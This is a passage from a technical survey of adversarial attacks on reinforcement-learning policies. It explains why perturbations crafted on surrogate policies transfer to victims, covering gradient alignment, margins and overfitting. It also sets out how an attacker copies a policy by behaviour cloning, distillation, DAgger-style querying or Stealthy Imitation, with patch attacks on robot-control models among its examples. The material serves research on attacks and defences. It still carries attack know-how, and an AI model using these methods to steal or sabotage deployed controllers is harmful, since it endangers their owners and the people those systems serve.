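At any ε between 0.002 and 0.02, the direct attack flips the action and the transferred attack fails. Yet the surrogate isn't useless. An A of 0.1 means that it has the right sign for 55% of the victim's gradient, counted by weight, where guessing would give 50%. Because the small advantage adds up over thousands of inputs, the surrogate needs about a seventeenth of the budget that random signs do. (Half of all random patterns have a negative A and push the wrong way.)

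The last row assumes equal weights. If only 1% of the inputs affected the decision, the typical A for random signs would be about 1/17 and the budget about 0.034, not far above the surrogate's 0.02. A transferred attack can therefore look impressive even when random noise would have damaged the victim almost as badly.

The victim receives many observations in an episode, each with its own margin. If A were the same for all of them, a transferred attack with budget ε would flip as many actions as a direct attack with budget Aε. A plot of flip rate against ε would have the same shape for both attacks, but stretched along the ε axis for the transferred attack. This fits the Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues, where knowing the victim's algorithm mattered most at small ε.

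The linear approximation gets worse as the budget ε grows. For a smooth network, the bound on the error grows with the square of ε, so a budget ten times larger allows an error a hundred times larger. Huang and colleagues point out that deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces, which is why a single FGSM step works at all. But the figure of 0.34, a third of the way from black to white, is far too large for a linear model to be reliable, so it shows only that random signs are very inefficient.

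### Measurements of alignment

The idea that transfer depends on the angle between two gradients comes from work on classifiers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the L2 version of the result above. Under that norm the attacker moves along the surrogate's gradient itself instead of its signs, and the victim's loss rises by

$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon\, \cos\theta\, \lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert_2$$

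where θ is the angle between the two gradients and the last factor is the size of the victim's. The cosine is thus the fraction of the direct attack's effect that survives the transfer, and it does the job that A does for FGSM.

They tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Each victim learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from 5,900 different ones. When a surrogate and victim had a higher cosine, the transferred attack tended to come closer to causing as many errors as the direct attack, and the correlation was statistically significant.

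*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested whether gradient alignment causes transfer or only correlates with it. The experiment used 16 pairs of small digit classifiers. Training pushed the two classifiers' gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. This is good evidence that alignment affects transfer, at least for small networks on an easy task.

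For large networks, the cosines are tiny. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories and found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. The directions are therefore close to perpendicular, but the cosines are still well above chance, since two random directions across roughly 150,000 inputs would typically have a cosine of about 0.003, positive or negative. By the L2 formula, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.02 needs fifty times the budget.

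When their attacks typically changed a pixel by 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels out of 255, the perturbed photographs always fooled the network they were made for, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. When the typical change was about 23 grey levels, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% correctly. Gaussian noise transferred much worse than these attacks.

The extra perturbation needed to fool a second network can also be small. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far an image of a digit has to move before a network classifies it differently. Along the adversarial direction, one network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation about 20% larger than the minimum was therefore enough, on average, to fool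 both. It is unknown where Atari policies fall between this 20% and the fiftyfold increase for photographs.

Low alignment also allows many different perturbations to work. Tramèr and colleagues prove that up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with the same gradient, so a cosine of 0.1 allows up to 100. An appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a similar construction for patterns of plus and minus signs, the kind that FGSM produces. Two surrogates may therefore both fool a victim even if their perturbations are perpendicular to each other.

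This also suggests why it helps to attack several surrogates at once, as Pan and colleagues did with simulated robots. In the ideal case, adding all hundred patterns recovers the victim's signed gradient exactly, because the errors cancel. Real surrogates share some of their errors, so combining them helps less, but the improvement can still be large. When Liu and colleagues crafted perturbations on four of their networks together, the fifth classified at most 6% of the images correctly, even though the typical change per pixel had fallen to about 17 grey levels.

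Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for policies trained with different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Huang and colleagues recorded returns, not gradients. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) came closest. It compared saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. A separately trained agent's map looked very similar to the victim's, but this was a single example from Seaquest, judged by eye.

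Measuring gradient alignment directly would take little compute. It needs two trained policies, a few thousand stored observations and one backward pass per policy for each observation. For now, low alignment between algorithm families is an inference from the weaker transfer, which differences in the victims' margins could partly explain.

Korkmaz found transfer between games, which suggests that alignment within the DQN family may be fairly high. Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions belong to the training environments and reflect features that every policy learns. If that held for all algorithms, DQN and PPO policies should be well aligned too, but the experiments included only DQN-type policies.

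### Why two policies' gradients might differ

DQN learns to predict returns, while A3C and PPO adjust probabilities, but some of the difference between these training objectives cancels out. If all the action values rise together because the game is going well, neither the margin nor the softmax probabilities change, so the gradient used to craft the attack stays the same. Multiplying the victim's scores by ten makes g ten times larger but doesn't change its signs.

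A different objective could still lead the networks to rely on different features or rank the rival actions differently. Suppose the surrogate's second choice is to move up and the victim's is to stand still. The perturbation then pushes the victim towards an action it may be far from choosing. Something similar happens with photographs. When Liu and colleagues crafted perturbations to produce one particular wrong label, another network gave that label to at most 4% of the images. The problem should be milder for policies, because a policy with three actions has far fewer wrong answers than a classifier with 1,000 labels.

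The best evidence on the effect of training objectives comes from Inkawhich and colleagues. They used recordings of the victim's play to train one network to predict the next frame of an Atari game and another to predict the coming return. Neither network chooses actions, but perturbations crafted on them still damaged DQN and PPO agents. The researchers had trained those agents to withstand uniform random noise, so the noise-like part of the perturbation is unlikely to explain the damage. They propose that the surrogate only needs a loss gradient with a similar shape to the victim's, up to a constant factor. The attacks generally needed a larger ε than those from a retrained surrogate, so a different objective probably weakens transfer but doesn't prevent it.

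Those networks had learned from the same situations that the victim met. A retrained surrogate doesn't have this advantage, so a second possible cause of poor transfer is a difference in the states visited during training. Using different data seems to do little harm in ordinary classification. In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, attacks built on surrogates trained on a fifth of the surrogate data, none of it shared with the victim, transferred about as well as attacks built on surrogates trained on all of it. But the surrogate and victim images came from the same distribution. Two policies that play differently collect different distributions of frames, and training doesn't correct a network's gradient in situations it never visits. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that this makes the shapes of decision boundaries differ more between reinforcement-learning agents than between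 classifiers.

Shared data do not guarantee transfer either. In Kalra and colleagues' work, the robot policies all learned from the same kind of recorded demonstrations, but some attacks barely transferred between them. Attacks also sometimes failed to transfer between the two networks that Behzadan and Munir trained on one replay memory. Since those networks had the same data, the failures probably came from random initialisation and other randomness in training.

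Random starting weights still matter after millions of updates, plausibly because many inputs in an Atari frame hardly vary during play. The training data therefore contain little information about how the network should respond when those inputs change, and its response may still depend partly on the starting weights. An infinity-norm attack changes all of these inputs. Inkawhich and colleagues found that slight uniform noise markedly lowered the scores of ordinary agents, which they attribute to the narrow range of frames seen in training. Their finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

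Work on image models suggests a similar explanation. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a part that other models share and a part specific to the surrogate. Most of the surrogate-specific part is high-frequency, meaning it varies sharply from one pixel to the next. FGSM gives this part more weight because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny, accidental entry changes its pixel by the same ε as a large, meaningful one.

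Architecture can't explain the drop in transfer between algorithms that Huang and colleagues observed, because all their policies used the same one. Architecture also had only a modest effect on the photograph classifiers. Three of the five networks were ResNets of different depths, and the cosines between them were 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the other pairs. Even so, attacks from one ResNet did not consistently transfer to another ResNet better than attacks from other kinds of network.

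Architecture matters more when it limits which features a model can use. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then altered two central pixels of every image so that they had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of these two pixels perfectly predicts the digit, but only the quadratic model can use it. After training on the altered images, both models were still accurate and vulnerable to attack, but neither's adversarial examples worked on the other.

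Atari policies trained with the same algorithm already differed in their starting weights and in the frames they collected. The further loss of transfer between algorithms must therefore come from the objective, a larger difference in the states visited, or other training settings that changed along with the algorithm. Separating these causes would require an experiment such as training a DQN and an actor-critic policy on the same fixed log of play.

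### Why L1 perturbations might be an exception

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, L1 perturbations crafted on a policy trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those crafted on the target policy itself. No experiment has tested the following explanation on policies, so it is a hypothesis.

At ε = 0.001, the L1 budget lets the attacker change 28 inputs completely, and the best first-order choice is the 28 with the largest gradient entries. If these are spread evenly over the four stacked frames, the attacker can change seven pixels in each. That is enough to draw or erase a ball, which covers only a few pixels at this resolution.

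In the invented example above, an infinity-norm attack with ε = 0.001 and full access narrows the margin by 0.001 × 250 = 0.25, half of what it needs. An L1 attack at the same ε would do no better if it changed inputs of average importance. But if the 28 chosen inputs matter ten times as much as the average one, it shifts the scores by 2.5, five times the margin. The L1 attack also needs the surrogate to identify only a few important pixels and the direction in which to change them, while the infinity-norm attack depends on the signs of thousands of minor entries, which there is little reason to expect the two policies to share. Any policy that returns the ball must respond strongly to bright pixels along the ball's path, whichever algorithm trained it.

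The choice of pixels seems essential. Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, attacked a photograph classifier with PGD under an L1 budget but allowed changes only to a randomly selected set of inputs. When the set was small, adversarial examples were hard to find even with a large budget. Changing a few inputs drastically is not enough, so a surrogate that finds the right ones is valuable. Korkmaz's finding that sparse perturbations transferred better between games is consistent with this.

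Another possible reason direct and transferred L1 attacks look similarly effective is that L1 attacks were the most damaging kind at equal ε, so both may have pushed the victim close to its lowest possible score. This could be only part of the explanation. Two tests could separate it from the first explanation: comparing direct and transferred attacks at smaller ε, and checking how many of the 28 most important inputs a DQN policy and an A3C policy share.

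### Margins, smoothness and one-way transfer

Transfer between two policies can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, even though the angle between their gradients at a given observation is the same in both directions. The weighted agreement A can differ slightly with direction because its weights come from the victim, but the larger asymmetry comes from the ratio m/‖g‖₁. This ratio is the budget at which a direct attack on the victim succeeds, and it does not depend on the surrogate.

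Suppose that a direct attack flips policy P's action at ε = 0.01 and policy Q's at ε = 0.002, and that A is 0.1 in both directions. A perturbation crafted on P then flips Q's action at ε = 0.02, while one crafted on Q needs ε = 0.1 to flip P's. At a budget of 0.05, perturbations transfer only from P to Q.

This ratio is also comparable across algorithm families such as DQN and PPO, whose margins have different units. Multiplying all of a policy's scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the gradient by ten, so the ratio stays the same. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes alone across learning methods. One of their logistic classifiers had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the easiest to fool.

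Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) reach a similar result for perturbations restricted to a few directions, including a single fixed pattern added to every input, like Korkmaz's. They derive lower bounds on the share of inputs for which such a perturbation can fool a classifier. The bounds depend on the ratio of the classifier's output to the size of its gradient (the L2 counterpart of m/‖g‖₁) and on how well the allowed directions align with the gradient.

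Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, prove an upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do, whether transferred or direct. The limit depends on how smoothly the policy's actions vary with the state, so an attack can do little damage if small changes in the observation cause only small changes in behaviour. They argue that methods such as DDPG tend to produce smooth policies and should therefore be more robust, and their experiments support this.

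A smooth policy may also make a better surrogate, which would increase the asymmetry. Demontis and colleagues found that strongly regularised models, whose training penalises complexity, had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better than weakly regularised models of the same type. As surrogates, they also produced attacks that transferred better on average. This is because the loss of a complex model has many local bumps that shift when the model is trained on a different sample of data, so an attack that climbs one of them doesn't raise the loss of another model.

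However, a model's robustness alone is a poor guide to how well it works as a surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 image classifiers, all trained to resist attack, by how well they withstood a strong direct attack, then tested whether the more robust ones made better surrogates. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack, and the paper concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. Because all 68 were trained to resist attack, this doesn't contradict the difference between ordinary and strongly regularised classifiers, but an attacker shouldn't expect to gain by choosing the most robust surrogate available.

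In the robot experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the SAC policy for HalfCheetah may be an example of a fragile policy that makes a poor surrogate. Random shifts of the robot's position made it fail in 4.40% of trials, compared with 0.36% to 1.63% for the other policies. Searching for adversarial states raised SAC's failure rate only to 5.88%, and the states found this way rarely transferred. If almost any shift can make a policy fail, a shift that succeeds on it is weak evidence of what would make a more robust policy fail. The formula applies to these attacks only by analogy, because they moved the robot itself and used no gradients.

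### What the theorems guarantee

Several recent papers give formal bounds on transfer, and their conditions are as informative as their conclusions. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), an upper bound on the chance of transfer has this quantity in its denominator:

$$\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2$$

Here ℓ_min is a loss term that roughly corresponds to the margin, B limits the size of both models' gradients, S̄ is the highest similarity between those gradients, and β limits how fast the gradients change. The bound on transfer falls as this quantity grows, so it is lower when the budget and gradients are small, the similarity is low and the models are smooth.

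The bound holds only for perturbation budgets small enough to keep the quantity positive, and it depends only weakly on gradient alignment. Going from identical gradients (S̄ = 1) to perpendicular ones (S̄ = 0) lowers the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.71, whereas in the first-order calculation the same change removes the transferred effect entirely. The theorem therefore shows that smoothness and small gradients protect both models, but it can't explain a tenfold loss of effect.

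A condition in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) gives a more direct account of why small changes get lost. The paper concerns vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. It assumes that the victim's internal features are a linear function of the surrogate's, plus a remainder. From this it follows that

$$\text{change in victim} \;\ge\; \sigma \times \text{change in surrogate} \;-\; r$$

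where both changes are L2 distances in feature space, σ is the smallest factor by which the linear function can scale a change, and r is the most that the remainder can vary. If the attack moves the surrogate's features by less than r/σ, nothing guarantees any effect on the victim. A strong attack can outweigh the mismatch between the models, but a weak one may disappear in it.

Neither result uses the way two models were trained to predict how well they will align. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) doesn't either. It proves that one way of crafting perturbations beats another after a single gradient step, but it assumes that the surrogate's gradients separate the two methods in a way that carries over to the victim. Someone would still have to measure whether such conditions hold for two policies.

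### Why extra steps can overfit the surrogate

On an exactly linear network, PGD produces the same perturbation as FGSM, because the gradient has the same signs at every step. Any advantage PGD has on a real network therefore comes from following the curvature of the surrogate's loss. The victim's loss shares only some of that curvature, so PGD's later steps may fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate.

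Liu and colleagues compared two attacks at matched perturbation sizes. A 100-step optimisation fooled the surrogate on every photograph, while a single step along the gradient failed on 1% to 5% of them. On the other networks, however, the single step did about as well or better. When the surrogate was GoogLeNet, for instance, ResNet-152 still classified 39% of the optimised images correctly but only 25% of the single-step ones.

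Tramèr and colleagues found a more extreme case with an attack that looks for a perturbation inside the region where the surrogate is exactly linear. It succeeded on the surrogate for 93% of test images, but only 17% of its perturbations transferred, compared with 95% for the single-step method. Size may explain much of this difference, since the more exact method can find smaller perturbations, which barely cross the surrogate's boundary and so may not cross the victim's if it lies slightly further away. For the same reason, Demontis and colleagues recommend using the whole budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its mistake.

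Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains the weak results of an iterated attack on Atari agents. They argue that the problem should be worse when the surrogate has a different objective, and that even agents retrained with the same objective may have differently shaped decision boundaries because they gathered different data.

Extra steps are not always harmful. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) attacked networks that interpret radar signals, using one network as the surrogate for three others. For every attack method tested, the surrogate's gradients became more aligned with the victims' over roughly the first eight steps. But the method with the best alignment did not transfer best. The paper attributes this to the method settling into narrow regions where the two models' losses happened to coincide, so its success depended on the exact input values.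 *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) gives a related upper bound on the gap between the surrogate's loss and the victim's, which is smaller when the surrogate's loss varies less around the perturbed input.

Measuring alignment only at the unperturbed input can also mislead. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies attacks that randomly resize the image while crafting a perturbation against a photograph classifier. In all eight surrogate–victim pairs, sign agreement at the clean image did not predict on which images resizing changed the outcome, but agreement averaged over the attack's ten steps did. The victim's margin during the attack was an even better predictor. Studies that measure A between two policies should therefore record both A and the victim's margin at every step of the attack.

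## Copying a policy by watching it act

A retrained surrogate learns without any observations of the victim, so any agreement between their gradients has to come from the task they share. An attacker who can watch the victim can instead train a network to copy its behavior. Researchers call this imitation learning when the demonstrator cooperates, and model extraction or model stealing when the owner has not agreed to it. The methods overlap heavily. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) treats copying a policy from passive observation as a close relative of imitation learning, and uses DQfD, an imitation-learning technique that combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

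### Recording and training

The attacker records the victim's observations and the action it took on each one. The attacker doesn't need the rewards, but does need each observation in the form the victim received. For Pong, that is a stack of four shrunken grey frames, so an attacker who films the screen has to guess how the victim's software turns the screen into those frames.

The simplest way to use the recordings is behaviour cloning, which treats each observation as an input and the victim's action as its correct label. The copy outputs a probability p̂(a | o) for each action, and training minimises

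$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p(a_i \mid o_i)$$

over the N recorded pairs. The loss is zero when the copy gives probability 1 to every recorded action. For continuous actions, the usual replacement is the squared distance between the two actions. Adversarial imitation, which *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) used, instead trains the copy until a second network fails to distinguish its behaviour from the victim's. All these methods give the attacker an imitated surrogate on which to run FGSM or PGD.

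Such a copy is commonly judged by its accuracy, which is how well it performs the original task, or its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the target's predictions. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) takes these terms from earlier work on extraction. For a policy, an accurate copy earns the same return, while a faithful one takes the same actions, including the mistaken ones. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a copy can be usefully accurate and still miss the target's exact decision boundary. That matters to an attacker because a small perturbation works by pushing an observation across that boundary.

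Imitation often produces a copy with high return, but that copy can still be useless for crafting a gradient attack. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate experts, most of them on simple control tasks, where the copies almost always matched the expert's return. On Atari games, decision trees tended to outperform the other kinds of copy, but a tree's output changes only in jumps, so FGSM has no usable gradient.

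### What the victim's scores add

If the victim returns probabilities or action values, the attacker can use distillation. As Schott and colleagues describe it, a student network learns the teacher's soft output probabilities as well as its final choices. A standard loss is the average KL divergence between the victim's probabilities p and the copy's:

$$L_{\text{D}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p(a\mid o_i)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid o_i)}{\hat p(a\mid o_i)}$$

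A DQN outputs action values, so the attacker first converts them to probabilities with a softmax, usually after dividing them by a constant that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top action. Behaviour cloning is the special case in which p assigns probability 1 to the recorded action.

Suppose the victim gives the actions up, down and stay probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one observation, and 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on another. An attacker who logs only the most probable action records "up" both times. With the probabilities, the attacker can also see that the first decision is almost a tie between "up" and "down", so a small perturbation to that observation could switch the action to "down".

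A choice among three actions carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however many digits the scores behind it have. An idealised victim gives a sense of what this costs in queries. If the gap between two actions' scores were linear in Pong's 28,224 inputs, 28,225 well-chosen score queries would determine it exactly. With actions alone, the attacker can take two observations that produce different actions, query the midpoint, and keep whichever half still contains the change. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. It takes 28,224 such points to determine the boundary, so the attacker needs about ten times as many queries, and the result is only approximate. Extraction attacks on classifiers have used this kind of line search, according to *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*

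What a copy can learn from recorded actions also depends on the algorithm family. When a PPO policy picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, the copy can gradually learn from many similar observations that "down" comes up nearly half the time. A DQN that always takes its top action shows a near tie only through observations where the choice changes. If the copy can fit all the recorded choices, longer training keeps making it more confident, so its margins partly depend on when the attacker stopped training.

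### How the copy's errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains the copy on observations from the victim's play. If the copy plays the game itself, one mistake can take it to a state the victim never reached, where it has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. This mismatch between training and use is called distribution shift.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a bound from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the chance that the copy chooses a different action from the victim, averaged over the states the victim visits. (This ε is an error rate and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) If each step costs between 0 and 1 and an episode has T steps, the expected total costs J satisfy

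$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{victim}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and another because that mistake may spoil all the remaining steps. Ross and colleagues say that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the episode length.

For an invented example, take a copy that disagrees with the victim on 0.1% of the victim's states, and let every spoiled step cost 1. The expected number of spoiled steps depends on how quickly the copy recovers:

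| Steps per episode | Each mistake spoils 1 step | Each mistake spoils up to 5 steps | The first mistake spoils the rest | The bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | up to 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | up to 1 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | up to 5 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a copy agrees with the victim on 99.9% of the states the victim visits but never recovers from a mistake, doubling the episode from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average number of steps the copy spends off the victim's path. In a 1,000-step episode, it spends more than a third of the steps off that path on average.

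More recent theory gives behaviour cloning a stronger guarantee. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with the logarithmic loss given above and a deterministic victim that uses the same policy at every step, the performance gap between the copy and the victim grows at most in proportion to T.

Counting whole episodes shows why. Suppose the attacker chooses among a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the victim's. A candidate that departs from the victim in a fraction q of episodes agrees with all n recorded episodes with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The candidates that still match after n recordings therefore depart from the victim in at most about log|Π|/n of episodes. The copy loses at most T in reward in each such episode, so its average shortfall is about T log|Π|/n, where the older analysis gave T² log|Π|/n.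 In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the copy's shortfall did not grow with episode length once they had scaled the rewards to remove the effect of length.

The result assumes that the copy's network can represent the victim's policy, which an attacker who has never seen the victim's architecture can't check. For victims that sample their actions, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the total reward can grow with the length of the episode. By this measure, a DQN victim is easier to copy than a PPO victim, although the DQN victim's actions reveal less about its margins.

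### Querying the victim on the copy's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In the simplest version, the attacker would

1. record the victim playing and train a copy on the recordings;
2. let the copy play, and save the states it reaches;
3. ask the victim which action it would take in each of those states;
4. add the answers to the existing data and train a new copy on everything;
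5. repeat from step 2, and keep the copy that does best on validation data.

The recordings then include the states that the copy's mistakes lead to, along with the actions the victim takes to recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the victim takes over immediately afterwards. With enough rounds and data, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the copies visit. The five-step column of the table corresponds to u = 5. If a single mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

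How much DAgger helps in practice depends on the task. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the demonstrator as DAgger does can't improve on behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. This general result does not rule out gains on particular tasks, and in the 2025 comparison of 40,000 copies, behaviour cloning was less efficient than DAgger in the environments tested.

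An attacker needs a lot of access to use DAgger. They must have an environment for the copy to act in and a victim they can query on observations they choose. Logs alone are not enough, because they only contain the victim's actions in states it reached.

### When the attack starts to work

These bounds apply when the copy chooses the actions. In an attack, the victim usually chooses them, and the copy only supplies gradients for computing perturbations. Until the first perturbation succeeds, the victim keeps visiting the kind of states the copy was trained on, and the copy's errors do not accumulate.

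The attack itself causes distribution shift, because a perturbation that changes the victim's action may lead the victim into a state that no recording contains. The attacker must then use the copy's gradient in that state to compute the next perturbation. The copy is therefore likely to be least reliable just after the attack begins to work, even if it has a high match rate on recordings of normal play.

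Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how far an attack can take a policy from its normal course. They placed a small adversarial patch in the camera images of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm from images and written instructions. They then removed the patch and let the policy continue from wherever the arm and the objects had ended up. From the state reached five action chunks (two seconds) after the patch first measurably affected its actions, the policy completed only 36.2% of a set of long tasks. It completed 89.9% when the researchers instead added random errors of the same size to the robot's actions, and 95.7% when they used a patch of random pixels.

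The adversarial errors thus led to much worse states than random errors of equal size. The experiment had no imitated surrogate, so it doesn't show how quickly a copy's gradients deteriorate in such states. But one chunk after the patch took effect, the policy could already complete only 70.7% of the tasks, compared with 97.3% after random errors. This suggests that a copy whose gradients are reliable for only the first second might still cause most of the damage.

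Pong is different because play restarts after every point. The attacker has to win 21 points, but each restart returns the victim to situations that the recordings cover.

An attacker could adapt DAgger to this problem by recording the victim's actions in the states it reaches under attack. If the attacker can see those actions during the attack, this needs no extra queries, because each perturbed observation also serves as a query. The copy could then improve during the attack, but the earlier perturbations would have been computed from poorer gradients.

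*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) sets a more ambitious goal, a copy whose output stays within a chosen distance ψ of the victim's in every possible state. Recordings can't guarantee this because they never cover every state, so the paper assumes the attacker has a noisy version of the victim's training objective. This strong assumption makes the attack somewhat more like retraining.

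### Same actions, different gradients

A copy can match the victim on every recorded observation and still have the wrong gradient. The recordings constrain the copy's outputs at the points the victim visited, but the gradient measures how the outputs change as the input moves away from those points, often in directions that never occur in normal play.

A small example with two pixels makes this concrete. Suppose their brightness values x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the recordings, and write the rival action's score minus the chosen action's as

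$$\text{victim: } 3x_1 - x_2 - c \qquad\qquad \text{copy: } -x_1 + 3x_2 - c$$

with c a constant. Whenever x₁ = x₂ = x, both expressions equal 2x − c. The copy therefore reproduces the victim's actions, and even the gap between its scores, on every recorded observation. Now apply FGSM to the copy. It lowers x₁ by the budget ε and raises x₂ by ε, which raises the copy's expression by 4ε. The victim's expression falls by 4ε. The perturbation makes the victim more committed to its original action, and the sign agreement A is −1, the worst possible.

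More recordings of the same kind don't help. The two inputs are always equal, so each training step changes both of the copy's weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. Distillation has the same problem because its extra detail concerns the same observations. Pixels in a real game rarely match so exactly, but large areas of an Atari screen change together, which has a similar effect.

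Matching the victim's scores at every input would help the copy match its gradients, but the gradient error shrinks more slowly than the score error. If the copy's score gap stays within ψ of the victim's at every input, and the slope of the difference between the two gaps changes at a rate of at most L, then their slopes along any direction differ by at most √(2ψL). Halving that limit requires a score error four times smaller. For a network with sharp bends, L is large or no finite L exists, so the scores can agree closely while the gradients are quite different.

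In Kalra and colleagues' experiments with robot policies, a perturbation crafted on Vanilla BC barely harmed Diffusion Policy on the nut-and-peg task, while one crafted on a separately trained Diffusion Policy reduced the target's success rate to 12%. Neither source policy was trained to copy the target, so the result is weak evidence of how often a deliberate copy would fail.

An attacker who can query the target can test changes to the input that the recordings don't cover. In a well-known extraction method for classifiers, which *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* attributes to Papernot, the attacker moves each input a step along the sign of the copy's gradient, gets the target's label for the result, and retrains the copy on the enlarged set. The new queries test directions in which the copy's predictions change, and an attack will push inputs in those same directions.

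In the two-pixel example, such a query would lower x₁ and raise x₂. If the victim returned scores, the first answer would expose the copy's error, because the victim's score gap would move in the direction opposite to the copy's prediction. If the victim returned only actions, its choice would stay the same. The attacker would learn from this only if the copy had predicted a switch, so the step would have to be large enough to move the copy across its decision boundary.

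### Copying without the environment

An attacker may be able to submit any input to a controller and read the resulting action, but have no recordings of it at work and no simulator of its environment. The attacker then doesn't know which inputs the controller receives in normal use. Stealthy Imitation, published in 2024, addresses this case. Zhuang (2025), in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, presents it as a way to steal control policies without access to their environment.

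Guessing inputs at random wastes nearly all the queries. If a controller takes 17 numbers as input, an attacker might sample each one from a range twice as wide as its normal range. Even if each sampled range contains the whole normal range, only one query in 2¹⁷, or 131,072, has all 17 numbers in their normal ranges. A copy that uses its capacity to fit the other queries may match the controller's answers well and still control the machine badly.

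The method relies on an observation about difficulty: the victim is harder to imitate when the queries follow the same distribution as its usual inputs. A likely reason is that a controller makes its finest distinctions within its normal range, whereas far outside it the output may sit at an extreme value that is easy to copy. The attacker can therefore use difficulty as a clue to where the normal range lies:

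1. Start with a guess at the distribution of inputs, and draw queries from it.
2. Record the victim's actions and train a copy on them.
3. Train a reward model that separates the victim's responses from the copy's.
4. Use the reward model to shift the guessed distribution towards inputs on which the copy is still easy to tell apart, and repeat.

Stealthy Imitation consistently outperformed earlier data-free extraction methods, which the researchers had adapted to policies, across a range of control tasks with many input variables. The researchers also proposed a countermeasure that made the attack much less effective.

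Describing the victim's inputs with a distribution is more practical for a few dozen sensor readings than for images. Almost no random setting of 28,224 pixel values resembles a game of Pong, so the attacker would need a model that generates plausible screens. Getting screens from recordings or an emulator would usually be easier.

For sensor inputs, however, artificial queries could have an advantage over recordings because they can vary each reading independently. If two readings always rise and fall together in normal operation, recordings can't separate their effects. A copy trained on such queries might therefore have better gradients than one trained on the same number of recorded steps. Zhuang's concern is the theft of a working controller as intellectual property, for which the copy's accuracy matters most. Testing whether queries improve the gradients would require crafting perturbations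 on both kinds of copy and comparing how many of the victim's actions they flip.

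## Identifying the training algorithm before copying the policy

Behaviour cloning fits a copy directly to recorded actions. An attacker who has the victim's environment can also train the copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for behaving like the victim, but must then choose a training algorithm. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that this algorithm should come from the same family as the one that trained the victim. Their attack uses a classifier to guess the family from the victim's actions, then trains a copy with an algorithm from that family.

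The assumed attacker can run the victim in its normal environment and watch each state and action, but can't alter the states or see any scores. The attacker doesn't know the victim's training algorithm or network design.

### The definition and the theorem

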